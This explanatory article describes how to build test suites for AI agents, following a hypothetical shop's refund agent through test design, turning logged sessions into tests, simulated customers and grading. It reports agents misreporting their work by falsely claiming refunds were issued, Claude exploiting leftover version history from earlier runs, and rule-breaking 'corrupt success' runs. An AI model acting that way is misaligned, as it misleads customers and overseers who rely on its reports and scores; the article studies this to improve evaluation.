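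OpenAI's HealthBench Professional benchmark uses conversations that physicians wrote. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that the benchmark overrepresents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. This helps distinguish between strong models but makes the benchmark unsuitable for estimating how often the product fails in ordinary clinical work.

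The shop's experts are its support staff. If the shop asks them for test prompts, they will probably remember the worst disputes and describe them in the language of the refund policy. The shop might get better prompts by asking them what the customers actually wrote.

### Generating prompts from dimensions

A developer who simply asks a language model for test queries tends to get generic, repetitive ones, according to hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide by two people who teach a course on testing AI products. They recommend first listing *dimensions*, which are the ways requests can vary, and choosing those most likely to cause failures. For the shop's agent, the dimensions could be:

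| Who is asking | What they want | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A first-time customer with one order | A refund | Nothing |
| A regular customer with several orders | A replacement | The message fits two orders |
| Somebody who received the item as a gift | To know where an undelivered parcel is | More than 30 days have passed since delivery |
| | | The customer has a fact wrong |

Crossing the columns gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations, but six are impossible, which leaves 30. An undelivered parcel has no delivery date, which rules out three, and a customer with one order can't write a message that fits two, which rules out three more.

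The guide advises writing 20 combinations by hand before asking a model for more, because the work helps developers understand the problem. Crossing every value and then filtering guarantees that unusual combinations appear. A model that proposes combinations directly produces more realistic ones but misses rare situations. In a separate step, the model turns each combination into a message, which reduces repetitive phrasing. Three of the shop's 30 might become:

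- **Regular customer, refund, message fits two orders:** "Hello, I bought a blue water bottle from you and unfortunately it leaks. Could I please have a refund?"
- **Gift, replacement, more than 30 days since delivery:** "Hi, my sister gave me one of your lunch boxes for Christmas and the clasp has broken. Could you please send me a new one?"
- **First-time customer, undelivered parcel, fact wrong:** "Good morning, I placed my first order on 1 March and it hasn't arrived. Could you tell me where it is?" (The database dates the order 8 March.)

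Each of the three is polite and makes one clear request. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found that language models playing users were also always polite, and mostly formal. Human users were neutral far more often, and used casual and formal language about equally.

Suppose a customer in a small trial has the two bottle orders from the earlier example, delivered on 2 January and 5 March. On 12 March she writes, "blue bottle leaks, same as the last one did. want my money back for both". Her request matters more than her tone, though the developer could copy the tone into other prompts. In the generated prompt, the customer wanted one refund and had forgotten to say which bottle she meant. This customer wants refunds for both, but only the March bottle is still within the 30-day refund period. The agent should refund £24 for that bottle and explain why it can't refund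 the £22 for the other.

No combination in the table would have produced this case. The developer should add it to the suite with its own check and add "one message covers two orders with different answers" to the table's last column. The generated prompt can stay, since some customers may well write something like it.

According to the guide, generated prompts can be unrealistic for specialized documents, less widely used languages, and groups that models tend to misrepresent.

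### Cases where the agent should not act

If every case in the shop's suite ends in a refund, an agent that refunds everybody will pass the database checks as long as it picks the right item and amount. Anthropic faced this problem when building tests for web search in Claude.ai, because a model that searched for almost everything could score well on a suite containing only questions that need a search. The team therefore included both questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from what it already knows, such as "who founded Apple?" The team needed many rounds of changes to both the model's instructions and the tests to get the balance right.

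Relying on complaints makes a one-sided suite more likely, because customers will often complain when they are wrongly refused a refund but probably won't when they get one they don't deserve. The shop will have to write many of the missing cases itself. It can change one fact in an existing case, such as by making the leaking bottle arrive 31 days ago instead of 29. To test whether the agent asks questions only when it needs to, the shop can run the original leaking-bottle prompt with and without the words "last week".

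### Starting with 20 to 50 cases

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple test cases drawn from real failures. Early in development, each change to an agent tends to have a large effect, which a small suite can detect. Teams often delay because they think they need hundreds of cases. Anthropic began testing its research system with about 20 queries that represented real use. At that stage, a change to the instructions might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, or from 6 passes to 16. An improvement from 80% to 85% would be one more pass, which could easily be luck.

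Before launch, these failures can come from staff, trial users and the checks that developers already make by hand. Anthropic also recommends writing tests for planned abilities before the agent has them. The hamel.dev guide generally advises against this because developers can't foresee how a language model will fail. It makes an exception for rules where they know exactly what counts as success. The shop's refund rules seem to fit that exception, so the shop can write tests for them first.

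In *How to Escape the Eval Cold Start Problem*, Bakhda argues that 20 to 50 examples were enough to test narrow agents, but that agents able to run arbitrary commands or browse the web can fail in far more ways. Bakhda says developers need production data to build good tests, but need good tests before they can go into production. Bakhda recommends launching as soon as it is safe, with spending caps, blocks on destructive actions and close monitoring. Bakhda's employer, HoneyHive, sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in this advice.

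The objection is weaker for the shop's agent, which can only look up orders and issue refunds. A developer also does not need a full launch to get real prompts. GDS collected more than 26,000 questions before opening its chatbot to all users of the app. The shop could offer its agent to a few hundred customers, with a low cap on refunds, and build its first test cases from what goes wrong.

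## How is a logged session turned into a test case?

To turn a logged conversation from the shop's trial into a test, the developer has to restore the starting environment, because the database has changed since then. The developer also has to define success, because the log records what the agent did but not what it should have done, and make sure that a new agent can't look up the old answer.

### From accepted code to a test at Meta

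Meta built tests from requests its programmers made to the coding assistant in their editor. *ProdCodeBench* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes the process, which is one of the most fully documented of its kind. A revised version of the paper calls the pipeline REAP and the resulting test set Harvest.

REAP starts with sessions in which a programmer typed one request and the assistant changed the code without further instructions. The researchers link each session to a code change that reviewers approved and the programmer merged, using the editor's record of every keystroke and of which AI-written code the programmer kept. Cursor also traces code back to prompts. This detail matters because people often keep only part of an agent's work. In SWE-chat, for example, Baumann and colleagues found that only 59% of the code agents wrote survived into the saved version. REAP excludes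 any change that came from more than one conversation, since a single prompt would then describe only part of the work.

The test also needs the code as it stood before the change. For a small open-source project, a tester can usually download the old version and run it with tools from that time. But Meta keeps the code of many projects in one huge repository, and many of its tools work only with recent code. Search tools index the latest version, and compilers can expire after as little as 30 days. REAP therefore takes the current code and undoes the accepted change. If later changes to the code conflict with undoing it, the researchers drop the task.

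Suppose a programmer asked the assistant to make a booking form reject past dates. Undoing the change lets past dates through again. A good test would check that the form rejects a booking for yesterday, so it should fail on the code without the change and pass on the code with it. Jha and colleagues call this a *fail-to-pass* test. Tests that pass on both versions can show whether an agent has broken something else.

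Running every test in the repository is impractical, so an automated search first proposes tests that are probably connected to the change, leaving out any that are disabled or known to be unreliable. A language model then discards requests that automated tests can't check, such as writing documentation or changing only the look of a page. Other filters remove automatic messages and prompts that reveal the answer. A second language-model classifier reads the change, searches the code and judges whether the change could affect each proposed test. Finally, REAP runs the remaining tests several times and keeps only those with stable results. The researchers checked the finished benchmark by running it with no code edits, and the solve rate was 0%.

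This process reduced tens of thousands of candidate changes to 132 tasks. Judging relevance before running the tests is useful because the runs alone can't distinguish a fail-to-pass test from one that fails once by accident and then passes. The automated search had proposed some tests of the second kind. The relevance check also increased the yield, since the pipeline produced only 108 tasks without it.

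The researchers compared both classifiers with human reviewers. The first classifier agreed with reviewers 87% of the time on whether a request was testable, and reviewers agreed with each other 85% of the time. The second agreed with reviewers 86% of the time on whether a test was relevant, and reviewers agreed with each other 70% of the time. The classifiers therefore seem to be about as reliable as a human reviewer, but the 70% suggests that "relevant" is a loose standard. In an earlier check, the relevance classifier had accepted a test because it belonged to the same part of the software as the changed code, although nothing else connected the two. Running the tests should catch many mistakes like this, but it can't recover a good test that the classifier rejected.

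Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. Jha and colleagues also compared a basic agent design with an advanced one, which had about three times as many tools, including better code navigation, and solved more tasks. In the first version of the study, Claude Opus 4.6 clearly beat GPT-5.1 Codex in the basic design, but the two performed similarly in the advanced one. GPT-5.1 Codex often ran out of steps in the basic design, where it spent 49% of its tool calls searching files, compared with 12% in the advanced design. Notes by Meta's developers on the company's coding conventions helped the agent most when its tools were weak. A company that planned to ship the advanced design but tested only the basic one might have chosen a model because it coped better with poor search tools.

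### Keeping the answer out of reach

A code change stays in the repository's history even after researchers undo it. If a prompt asks the agent to fix a failure "on diff D123", and D123 is the change that solved the task, the agent can fetch the solution by its number, so REAP removes such prompts. Jha and colleagues warn that tools can also leak the answer. A tool that displays the current local changes could show the agent exactly which lines the researchers had reversed.

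An agent can also find answers left over from earlier runs. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history from previous runs, and it recommends starting every run in a clean environment. For their business tasks, Li and colleagues reset the database before each run and give the agent its own session with the tools, so that one run can't affect another.

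A model may even have written the answer. In the first version of Meta's benchmark, about 65% of the retained changes consisted entirely of AI-written code. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks partly test whether a model can reproduce what it, or another model from the same family, wrote. This could favor new versions of whichever model powered the assistant. The researchers regularly replace old tasks with recent ones, which makes it less likely that a model saw the solutions in training but doesn't remove this advantage.

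### Converting a conversation from the shop

Suppose that on 18 March, during the shop's trial, a customer called Marta reports a cracked lunch box. She has two recent orders containing one. The agent refunds the lunch box in the newer order and tells her the money is on its way. Marta objects, and a member of staff cancels that refund and issues the right one. The developer could convert the log like this:

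| Part | Log | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Message | "hi its marta again, lid on the lunchbox is cracked. its the one that came with the bottle you refunded last week. that cards been cancelled btw can you use my new one" | The same, with "joanna" in place of "marta" |
| Date | 18 March | 3 June |
| Older order | Delivered 24 February: lunch box (£18) and bottle (£22, refunded 10 March) | Delivered 12 May: lunch box (£18) and bottle (£22, refunded 26 May) |
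| Newer order | Delivered 13 March: lunch box (£15, on sale) | Delivered 29 May: lunch box (£15, on sale) |
| Later events | Wrong refund, Marta's objection, correction by staff | Removed |

The developer cuts the conversation after Marta's request, because her later objection responds to a mistake that a new agent may not make and reveals which lunch box she meant. The developer should still read the removed part, because the staff member's correction shows what the agent should have done. If Marta had made her request in her third message, the test would need the earlier messages as context.

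The developer can't use an unedited copy of the current database, because it contains the staff member's refund and perhaps a note explaining the mistake, and either could reveal the answer to the agent. The developer has to remove both but keep the bottle refund from the week before, which identifies the right order. The newer order must stay too, because without it the agent couldn't pick the wrong lunch box. The date also has to stay fixed, or the 30-day refund period would run out and the correct answer would become a refusal. The shop will probably need a backup or a history of changes to the database to rebuild all this, since the log contains only the records that the old agent looked up.

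*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes an alternative that doesn't require rebuilding the database. The software records the input and output of every model call and tool call in a run. A developer can then rerun chosen steps with new code while the software supplies the recorded results for the others. In one of the paper's six incidents, an agent used an order's ID number as the refund amount. The test sends the recorded request to a repaired refund tool and checks that the tool refuses it. The tests worked as intended in all six incidents. When the researchers made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, the tests caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. However, the researchers wrote the incidents, repairs and checks themselves, and used simulated models.

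This method is better for testing repairs to the software around a model than for testing a new model. A new model may look up an order that the old one never opened, so the recording has no result to return. (Some developers have another model invent one.)

Removing Marta's personal details is easier than preserving what made her request hard. The developer can replace her name, card numbers and order numbers, as long as the replacements match across the message and the database. Moving every date by exactly 11 weeks hides when she wrote and keeps "last week" true. Her clue about the bottle should stay in her own words, because almost any agent would pass the test if an editor replaced the clue with an order number.

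Automatic redaction could do similar damage, for instance by replacing both of Marta's card numbers with the same blank. Baumann and colleagues used one program to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers from SWE-chat, and another to remove passwords and access keys. That is enough for a collection people will read, but a test also has to run, so Chawla and Koul's software removes sensitive values while keeping the structure the checks depend on. Li and colleagues' invented records also preserve the relationships between customers, orders, payments and support history. Whether the shop may use Marta's message at all is a separate legal question.

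### Would two experts agree?

The developer might first define success as exactly one new refund, of £18, for the lunch box in the older order, to the card that paid for it. Anthropic considers a test case good if two experts in the subject would independently reach the same verdict on it. Suppose the shop shows two of its support staff a run that meets the developer's definition. One passes it because the rules say that refunds go to the original card. The other fails it because the customer said that card had been cancelled, and would have referred the request to a colleague. Both verdicts are reasonable, so the test case isn't ready to use.

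Gaps like this can distort a comparison between models. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found that seven of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, depended on rules with more than one defensible reading. In two of these tasks, the policy mentioned compensating a customer after the agent had confirmed the facts and changed or cancelled the booking. Three models mostly treated the change or cancellation as a condition for compensation and didn't compensate the customer. The benchmark's correct answer was to give compensation, and only one of the models' 24 runs passed.

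The three models passed 37% of runs on the seven ambiguous tasks and 51% on the others. GPT-5, the strongest model on the other tasks, scored 32 points lower on the ambiguous ones, while the other two models each scored about five points lower. If the ambiguous tasks were simply harder, the strongest model would probably have had the smallest drop. Seven tasks are too few to establish a general pattern, but dropping them would have widened GPT-5's lead over the second-placed model from 12.5 to 16.2 points.

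The maintainers of τ³-bench, a later version, independently revised all seven tasks along with 22 others. They changed the customers' instructions or the expected answers and left the policy as it was. As a result, two tasks that depend on the same unclear clause now have opposite correct answers. Cao recommends clarifying the policy instead, which settles the question for every task that depends on that clause. The shop could add a rule that refunds go to the original card even if it is closed, and that the agent should tell the customer to ask the card's bank for the money. The live agent must get the same rule, or the test will measure a different agent from the one customers use.

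An ambiguous rule can be harmless if the agent's tools block the disputed action. Cao found two unclear rules in τ²-bench's retail policy, but neither affected any result because the tools blocked the actions in question. If the shop's refund tool accepted only the original card, the agent couldn't send the money elsewhere. The shop would still need a rule for whether the agent should issue the refund or hand the case to a colleague.

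### Solving the test before the agent does

Once the rule is settled, the developer writes a *reference solution*, which is a known correct result that passes every check. In this case, it refunds £18 to the closed card for the lunch box in the older order, and tells Joanna how to get the money from her bank. Running it on a fresh copy of the database shows that the test can be passed. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business software tasks, checks all 555 of its tasks this way. The shop should also confirm that the old agent's £15 refund fails the test, and that an agent that does nothing fails too.

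A reference solution can't show that the criterion is right, because the same person may have written both and made the same mistake in each. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancelled two flights and asked for the total cost of the others. These cost $402 and $306, so the agent correctly answered $708. It also made all the right changes to the database. The agent failed because the test required its reply to contain "1628".

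Anthropic treats a pass rate of 0% over many runs as a sign that a test is probably broken. In one public suite, some tasks required the agent to write a script but didn't specify where to save it, and the tests checked a particular location. Faulty tests can also produce more believable scores. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark whose graders rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After researchers fixed this and other faults and ran the model in a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

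Even the code change from the original session may fail the test made from that session. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues at Meta, 2026) turned coding sessions with several user messages into 109 tasks. The researchers could extract the original code change for 93 of them, and only 73 of those changes (78%) passed. About 35% of the unmet requirements were for things a code change can't contain, such as an explanation to the user. In other cases, the extracted change was incomplete or the original work was flawed. The researchers kept these requirements because the same ones apply to every agent. That is reasonable for comparing agents, but it makes the scores a poor estimate of how often agents succeed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 63% of its runs, compared with the 78% pass rate of the original changes.

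### What the filters leave out

REAP keeps only requests that led to an accepted change, so it drops those where the old agent failed and the programmer gave up. *CirrusBench* (2026) makes a similar selection in customer support, building its tests only from real cloud-service tickets that were successfully resolved. A resolved ticket is much easier to convert into a test case because it supplies a known answer.

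This selection can make a developer choose the wrong version. Suppose the shop's old agent resolved 800 of 1,000 requests, and the shop is comparing two new versions:

| | On the 800 resolved requests | On the 200 unresolved requests | On all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 95% | 30% | 82% |
| Version B | 93% | 60% | 86.4% |

Version B would help more customers, but version A would score higher on a suite built only from resolved requests. The suite would miss most of version B's improvement because it leaves out unresolved requests, which had the most room for improvement.

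REAP uses only single-message sessions, which excludes another large group. In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 16,000 agent sessions and found that 75.9% contained more than one user message. Users corrected the agent in 38.7% of these longer sessions and 2.0% of single-message sessions. From these figures, I calculate that about 98% of the sessions with a correction were longer ones.

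Part of this difference is inevitable, because a user can hardly correct an agent before it has done anything. The share of longer sessions varies by product and was only about half at JetBrains.

Requiring an automated test removes questions and investigations, including requests to explain existing code, the most common specific request in SWE-chat. Among coding tasks, REAP's relevance check kept about 84% of feature requests but only about 60% of requests to remove unused code, because deleting such code rarely makes a failing test pass.

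Jha and colleagues accept most of this criticism. They describe Harvest as a "high-confidence sample of testable production work", probably skewed towards cleaner and better-specified requests, and say that the excluded kinds of work need other evaluations. They built it mainly to compare models and agent designs on the same tasks. These points are a good answer to anyone who reads 58.2% as the success rate on all requests at Meta, but they defend the comparisons less well, because a filter can favor one model over another, as it favors version A in the shop's example. Still, the surviving tasks are clearly not trivial, since even the best model failed more than 40% of them.

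Keeping multi-message sessions corrects only part of the bias. Wu and colleagues kept such sessions, but they still needed public code, a recoverable starting point and a result they could check on their own machines. They ended up with 109 tasks from 11,260 sessions, just under 1%.

A developer can correct more of the bias by sampling sessions before filtering them by outcome. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 635,886 sessions with GitHub's cloud agent, included whether or not the agent succeeded. Someone still has to work out what success would have been in the failed sessions. In Marta's case, the staff member's correction supplies the answer. If Marta had closed the chat instead, an experienced member of staff would have had to write one.

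The shop doesn't need to do this for all 200 unresolved requests. It could convert 40 of them and 40 of the resolved ones, report the two pass rates separately, and weight them 20% and 80% when estimating overall success. Weighting can also partly correct for filters that remove too many requests of one kind. If the filters keep 60% of a kind, each kept request counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.67, requests. This assumes that the kept requests are as difficult as the removed ones, which may well be false. Weighting can't correct for kinds of request that the filters always remove, such as a customer asking which bottle would suit a six-year-old. The shop has to sample those separately and have a person or a model judge the answers.

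## Can a simulated user stand in for a real one?

Marta's request makes a good single-message test because her first message contains everything the agent needs. In many conversations, the agent also needs the customer's later messages. Suppose a customer writes "my blue bottle leaks, can i get a refund". The old agent lists her two bottle orders, with the newer one second, and she answers "the second one". A new agent may list the orders the other way round. If the test then sends the recorded answer, the agent will refund the wrong bottle, and the test will have caused the mistake. If the new agent finds the right order without asking, "the second one" will make no sense.

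The simplest remedy is to give the new agent the conversation so far and grade only its next reply, but then the developer doesn't learn how the conversation would have ended. Another is to set every user message in advance, as Slinko and colleagues did when they split coding tasks into three messages. Every agent then gets the same messages, so scores are easy to compare. However, each message has to make sense whatever the agent has done, so "now add a test" works but "no, the other one" doesn't. The third remedy is a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user and writes each message after reading the agent's reply.

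### How a simulated user works

In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues give the simulated customer a written instruction that the agent can't see. In one retail task, customer Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief". Her preference for the larger saving ensures that only one final database can be correct.

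The model playing Mei receives this instruction and the conversation, but not the agent's tool calls. It ends the run by writing a stop marker when the conversation appears finished. Code then checks that the agent returned the bottle and changed nothing else, and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. Any conversation that produces this result passes. τ-bench also ends a run after 30 agent actions. *SWE-DIVE* (2026), which turns coding benchmarks into conversations, limits the number of turns to prevent endless loops.

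Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated customer can miscalculate, forget things or fail to check what it agrees to. In one run, it accepted a lamp the agent recommended without checking its features. They argue that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that agents should cope with this. That is reasonable, but a success rate is only realistic if simulated customers make such mistakes about as often as real ones do.

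In τ²-bench, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave tools to the simulated customer as well as the agent. A phone company's agent, for example, may have to talk a customer through changing a setting on her own phone. The tools and the state of the phone limit what the simulated customer can do and report, so it is less likely to invent a result. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled everything themselves.

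### One agent and three simulated customers

The shop could write an instruction like this for the two-bottle case: "Your blue water bottle leaks and you want your money back. It came last week. The order number is 1041, but it's in an old email and you don't want to look for it. Give details only when asked. If the agent asks for the order number twice, leave." The correct result is a £24 refund for the bottle in order 1041.

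Suppose the agent has a bad habit of insisting on an order number, even though it can look up the customer's orders itself. A simulated customer who follows the instruction opens with "blue water bottle leaks, can i get my money back". When the agent asks for the order number, she replies "dont have it, came last week". This is enough to identify the order, but the agent asks for the number again and she leaves without a refund. Two other simulated customers hide the fault:

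| Simulated customer | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | Says the bottle came last week, and leaves when the agent asks for the number again | Fail |
| Too helpful | Opens with "Hello! The blue water bottle in order 1041 is leaking. Could I please have a refund?" | Pass |
| Too patient | Answers the second request with "Of course, let me check my email. It's 1041. Thanks for your help!" | Pass |

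A simulated customer can also make a good agent fail. If she won't say when the bottle arrived, even when the agent asks, the agent can't know which bottle to refund. The instruction to leave after two requests is a guess about how patient customers are, and the shop could check it against its trial logs.

### Comparisons with people

Two studies from 2026 replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people, while keeping the agent and the automatic checks the same. In the larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people in the US play the customers in all 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent, which used GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the 27 general-purpose models tested as simulated customers, at rates of up to 77.8%.

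The simulated customers probably made the agent's job easier by being more forthcoming and polite. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Words like "please" or "sorry" appeared in 15% of people's messages and 49% of GPT-4o's. When the agent opened the wrong flight booking, one participant repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologized in the same task and suggested something else the agent could do.

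Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. On 50 tasks, the simulated customer became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Across difficulty levels, the average gap between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulated customer grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

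The smaller study shows how a similar average can conceal errors. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most of the nine groups they compared. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent never passed in five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it always passed. The agent's average with the simulated customer was therefore 50% by design.

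With US participants, the agent's average pass rate was 45.2%, only about 5 points lower than with the simulated customer. But the gap within each of the six difficulty levels averaged 15 points. The agent passed 31% of the hardest tasks with people and none with the simulated customer, while at one of the middle levels it passed 39% with people instead of 60%. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be luck, because an agent that fails a task five times may well pass on the sixth try, whoever plays the customer. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, though each level had only three tasks.

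The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. Testing with a single simulated customer would not show this difference. Results also changed with the model that played the customer, as the same agent passed 67.0% of all 115 retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in that role and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

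An important weakness of both studies is that participants carried out assigned tasks rather than their own. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and attributed 62% of the failures to the participant and 24% to the agent. A participant can easily miss a detail in a written instruction, but a real customer is less likely to forget what she wants to return. Of the conversations that failed the automatic check in Zhou and colleagues' study, participants considered 71% successful. The gap between simulated and real users may therefore be smaller than these studies suggest. It could also be larger, since a customer waiting for her own money may lose patience sooner than someone paid to take part.

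Neither study can show whether simulated customers rank agents correctly, because people tested only one agent in each. The ranking would stay the same if simulated customers raised every agent's success rate by 14 points, but a customer who volunteers everything probably gives the most help to agents that are bad at asking questions, such as the shop's agent, which focuses too much on order numbers.

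### Models trained to behave like users

Companies train most language models to be helpful assistants, which prepares them poorly to play an impatient customer. Developers can instead train a model on what real users write. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other teams had trained to simulate users or to sound human. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four than with people. The researchers don't take the lower success rate as a sign of realism, because these models struggled to follow complex instructions. One model sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

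Phan, Huynh and colleagues at Meta seem to have come closer to simulating real users in *MIMESIS* (2026). They first trained two small models to write the user's next message in real conversations. They then added training conversations in which users had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. Finally, they rewarded the models for showing 13 habits observed in real users, such as gradually changing the requirements or not cooperating when asked to clarify.

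In Phan and colleagues' comparison on τ-bench, every purpose-built simulator kept the agent's success rate within 10.3 points of its rate with people, while three leading general-purpose models raised it by 19 to 21 points. However, they give the rate with people as 63.6%, the same figure Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2, but name GPT-5.5 as their agent. If they reused the older figure, some of the apparent increase may come from the newer agent being better, and the comparison doesn't show how far the purpose-built simulators are from people. A matching success rate would also be weak evidence that a simulator behaves realistically, since errors on easy and hard tasks can cancel out.

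There is better evidence that training a simulated user on real messages makes it more demanding. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants by having them practice with different simulated users. Assistants that had practiced with a role-playing model did much worse with a model trained on real users' messages. The assistant that had practiced with the model trained on real messages also did well with role-playing ones. A study in which people used the assistants found a similar pattern.

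### Sessions rebuilt from real coding work

Wu and colleagues built the 109 tasks of SWE-Together from real coding sessions. They base the simulated user on one particular person's messages. Its instructions list that person's later messages and the situation that prompted each one. After every agent turn, it reads a summary of the agent's work and decides whether to send a message, staying silent by default. If the original user objected to a change in the wrong file, for instance, the simulated user should object only if the new agent makes a similar mistake.

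This lets the researchers count how often each agent needs correcting, with a mild hint counted as a fifth of a correction. Claude Opus 4.8, the most successful of the seven models, needed 1.38 corrections per run, and MiniMax-2.7, the least successful, needed 2.17. Two agents that finish the same share of tasks can differ on this measure.

Four people compared real sessions with SWE-Together's simulated ones and mistook the simulated session for the real one 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But a simulated user can sound real without steering the agent as a real one would. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) found in *SWE-WhatIf* that when an agent left the recorded path, SWE-Together's simulator often had no fitting message and then accepted the work or told the agent to continue. A language model that reviewed the conversations found this in 96% of them.

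Kim, Wu and Kim built a simulator that works from what the original user wanted, what would have satisfied them and what prompted each request. To test it, they replayed 89 sessions with two versions of an agent. They told one to avoid actions that the real user had objected to, and the other to repeat them. If the simulated user is realistic, the first version should score better on a measure that combines success with how few messages the user has to send. When their simulator played the user, the first version won 66% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. It won 56% with SWE-Together's simulator and 51% with one modelled on SWE-INTERACT's. Only the 66% result was clearly better than chance.

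SWE-INTERACT shows that the simulated user's character affects how well agents do. Raghavendra and colleagues replaced their terse, exacting simulated developer with a neutral one who gave the requirements when asked. The agents then needed about half as many exchanges, and Claude Opus 4.8's success rate rose from 22.7% to 29.3%.

Changing the model that played the exacting developer reversed a ranking. With Claude Opus 4.7 in that role, GPT 5.5 solved 19 of the 75 tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 17. With GPT 5.5 in that role, GPT 5.5 solved 18 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 23. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, but someone testing with only one simulator might have trusted whichever ranking it produced.

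Kim, Wu and Kim also ranked five models with their simulator and compared the result with Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' coding sessions. The two rankings agreed on nine of the ten pairs of models. SWE-Together's ranking agreed with Agent Arena on eight pairs. The ranking from DeepSWE, a benchmark with no user, agreed on seven and had one pair tied. This is encouraging for rankings in general, but five models are too few to show that one simulator is better than another, or even that adding a simulated user helps.

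### What to test with people

The shop can safely use simulated customers to look for faults. If the agent refunds the wrong bottle after the simulated customer clearly said which one leaks, the developer has found a real bug. Simulated customers are also useful for rerunning the same case after each change, or testing how the agent responds to a customer who keeps demanding a refund she isn't entitled to. They are also cheap. Even in 2024, Yao and colleagues paid about 23 cents per conversation for the simulated customer.

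A pass is weaker evidence than a fault, since the simulated customer may have done part of the agent's work. The shop should run important cases with several simulated customers, each run by a different model, and read some of the conversations. Even if the results all agree, it shouldn't present the pass rate as the share of real customers the agent will help.

The shop also shouldn't ask a simulated customer how satisfied it was. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings than people did for being human-like, and higher ratings for willingness to use it again. The shop needs to test with real customers to find out when people give up, whether they trust the agent, and whether it serves some groups worse than others.

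Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The shop could do the second step with real customers seeking refunds, who would have no assigned errand to misread. It could test every candidate version with simulated customers, then compare the best two in another small trial with real ones.

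## How are answers to vague requests graded?

A customer who writes "this came broken, sort it out" might be happy with either a refund or a replacement, and an agent can word its reply in many acceptable ways. The leaking-bottle test had only one correct result because the customer asked for her money back and said when the bottle had arrived. If test prompts are as vague as real requests, the grader has to accept several good results and reject the bad ones.

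### What code, model judges and people can check

| Grader | What it can check | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The final database, exact amounts, which tools the agent called | Rejects good results its author didn't foresee, and can't judge what a message means |
| Model judge (a language model used as a grader) | The meaning of messages, and anything else the developer shows it | Believes confident claims, and may be too strict or too lenient |
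| Person | The same evidence, plus knowledge of the shop and its customers | Slow and expensive, and may disagree with colleagues |

Anthropic recommends code where possible, model judges where code isn't enough, and people mainly to check the other graders.

Code grades consistently, but it can repeat the same mistake every time. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark that resets its database to work out the correct result and never restores it. The first score is unaffected, but any software that reads the database afterwards gets the reset data instead of what the agent left there. The researchers' own harness read the database after the reset and passed a run that failed after they fixed the fault.

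A more worrying weakness of model judges is that they tend to accept the agent's account of what happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs from τ²-bench. In nearly half of the airline and retail failures, the agent ended by claiming to have done something it hadn't, such as issuing a refund. Advani then measured how often a judge rated a random false claim of success as more doubtful than a random real success. Guessing would score 50%, and none of the five judge models exceeded 65%, even when given the full task specification. The judges gave higher ratings to transcripts with confident closing language, regardless of what the agent had done.

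None of those judges was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may be harder to fool. But the shop can use code to check in the database whether the agent issued a refund, so it doesn't need a judge for that.

### When the steps matter

Checking the outcome is usually safer than prescribing steps, because agents find valid methods that a test's designers didn't foresee. But some steps matter even if the final database is correct. If the agent opens another customer's order while searching for the right one, it has breached that customer's privacy without changing any record. It may also issue a refund without permission, or promise a delivery date the shop can't meet. Anthropic's sample grader for a refund request requires the agent to verify the customer's identity.

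*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for runs that reach the correct final state by breaking a mandatory rule. Such runs may be common. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect τ²-bench scores and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). One frequent violation was messaging the customer and calling a tool at the same time, which the customer might never notice, so the 83% is a poor measure of how often an agent does something harmful.

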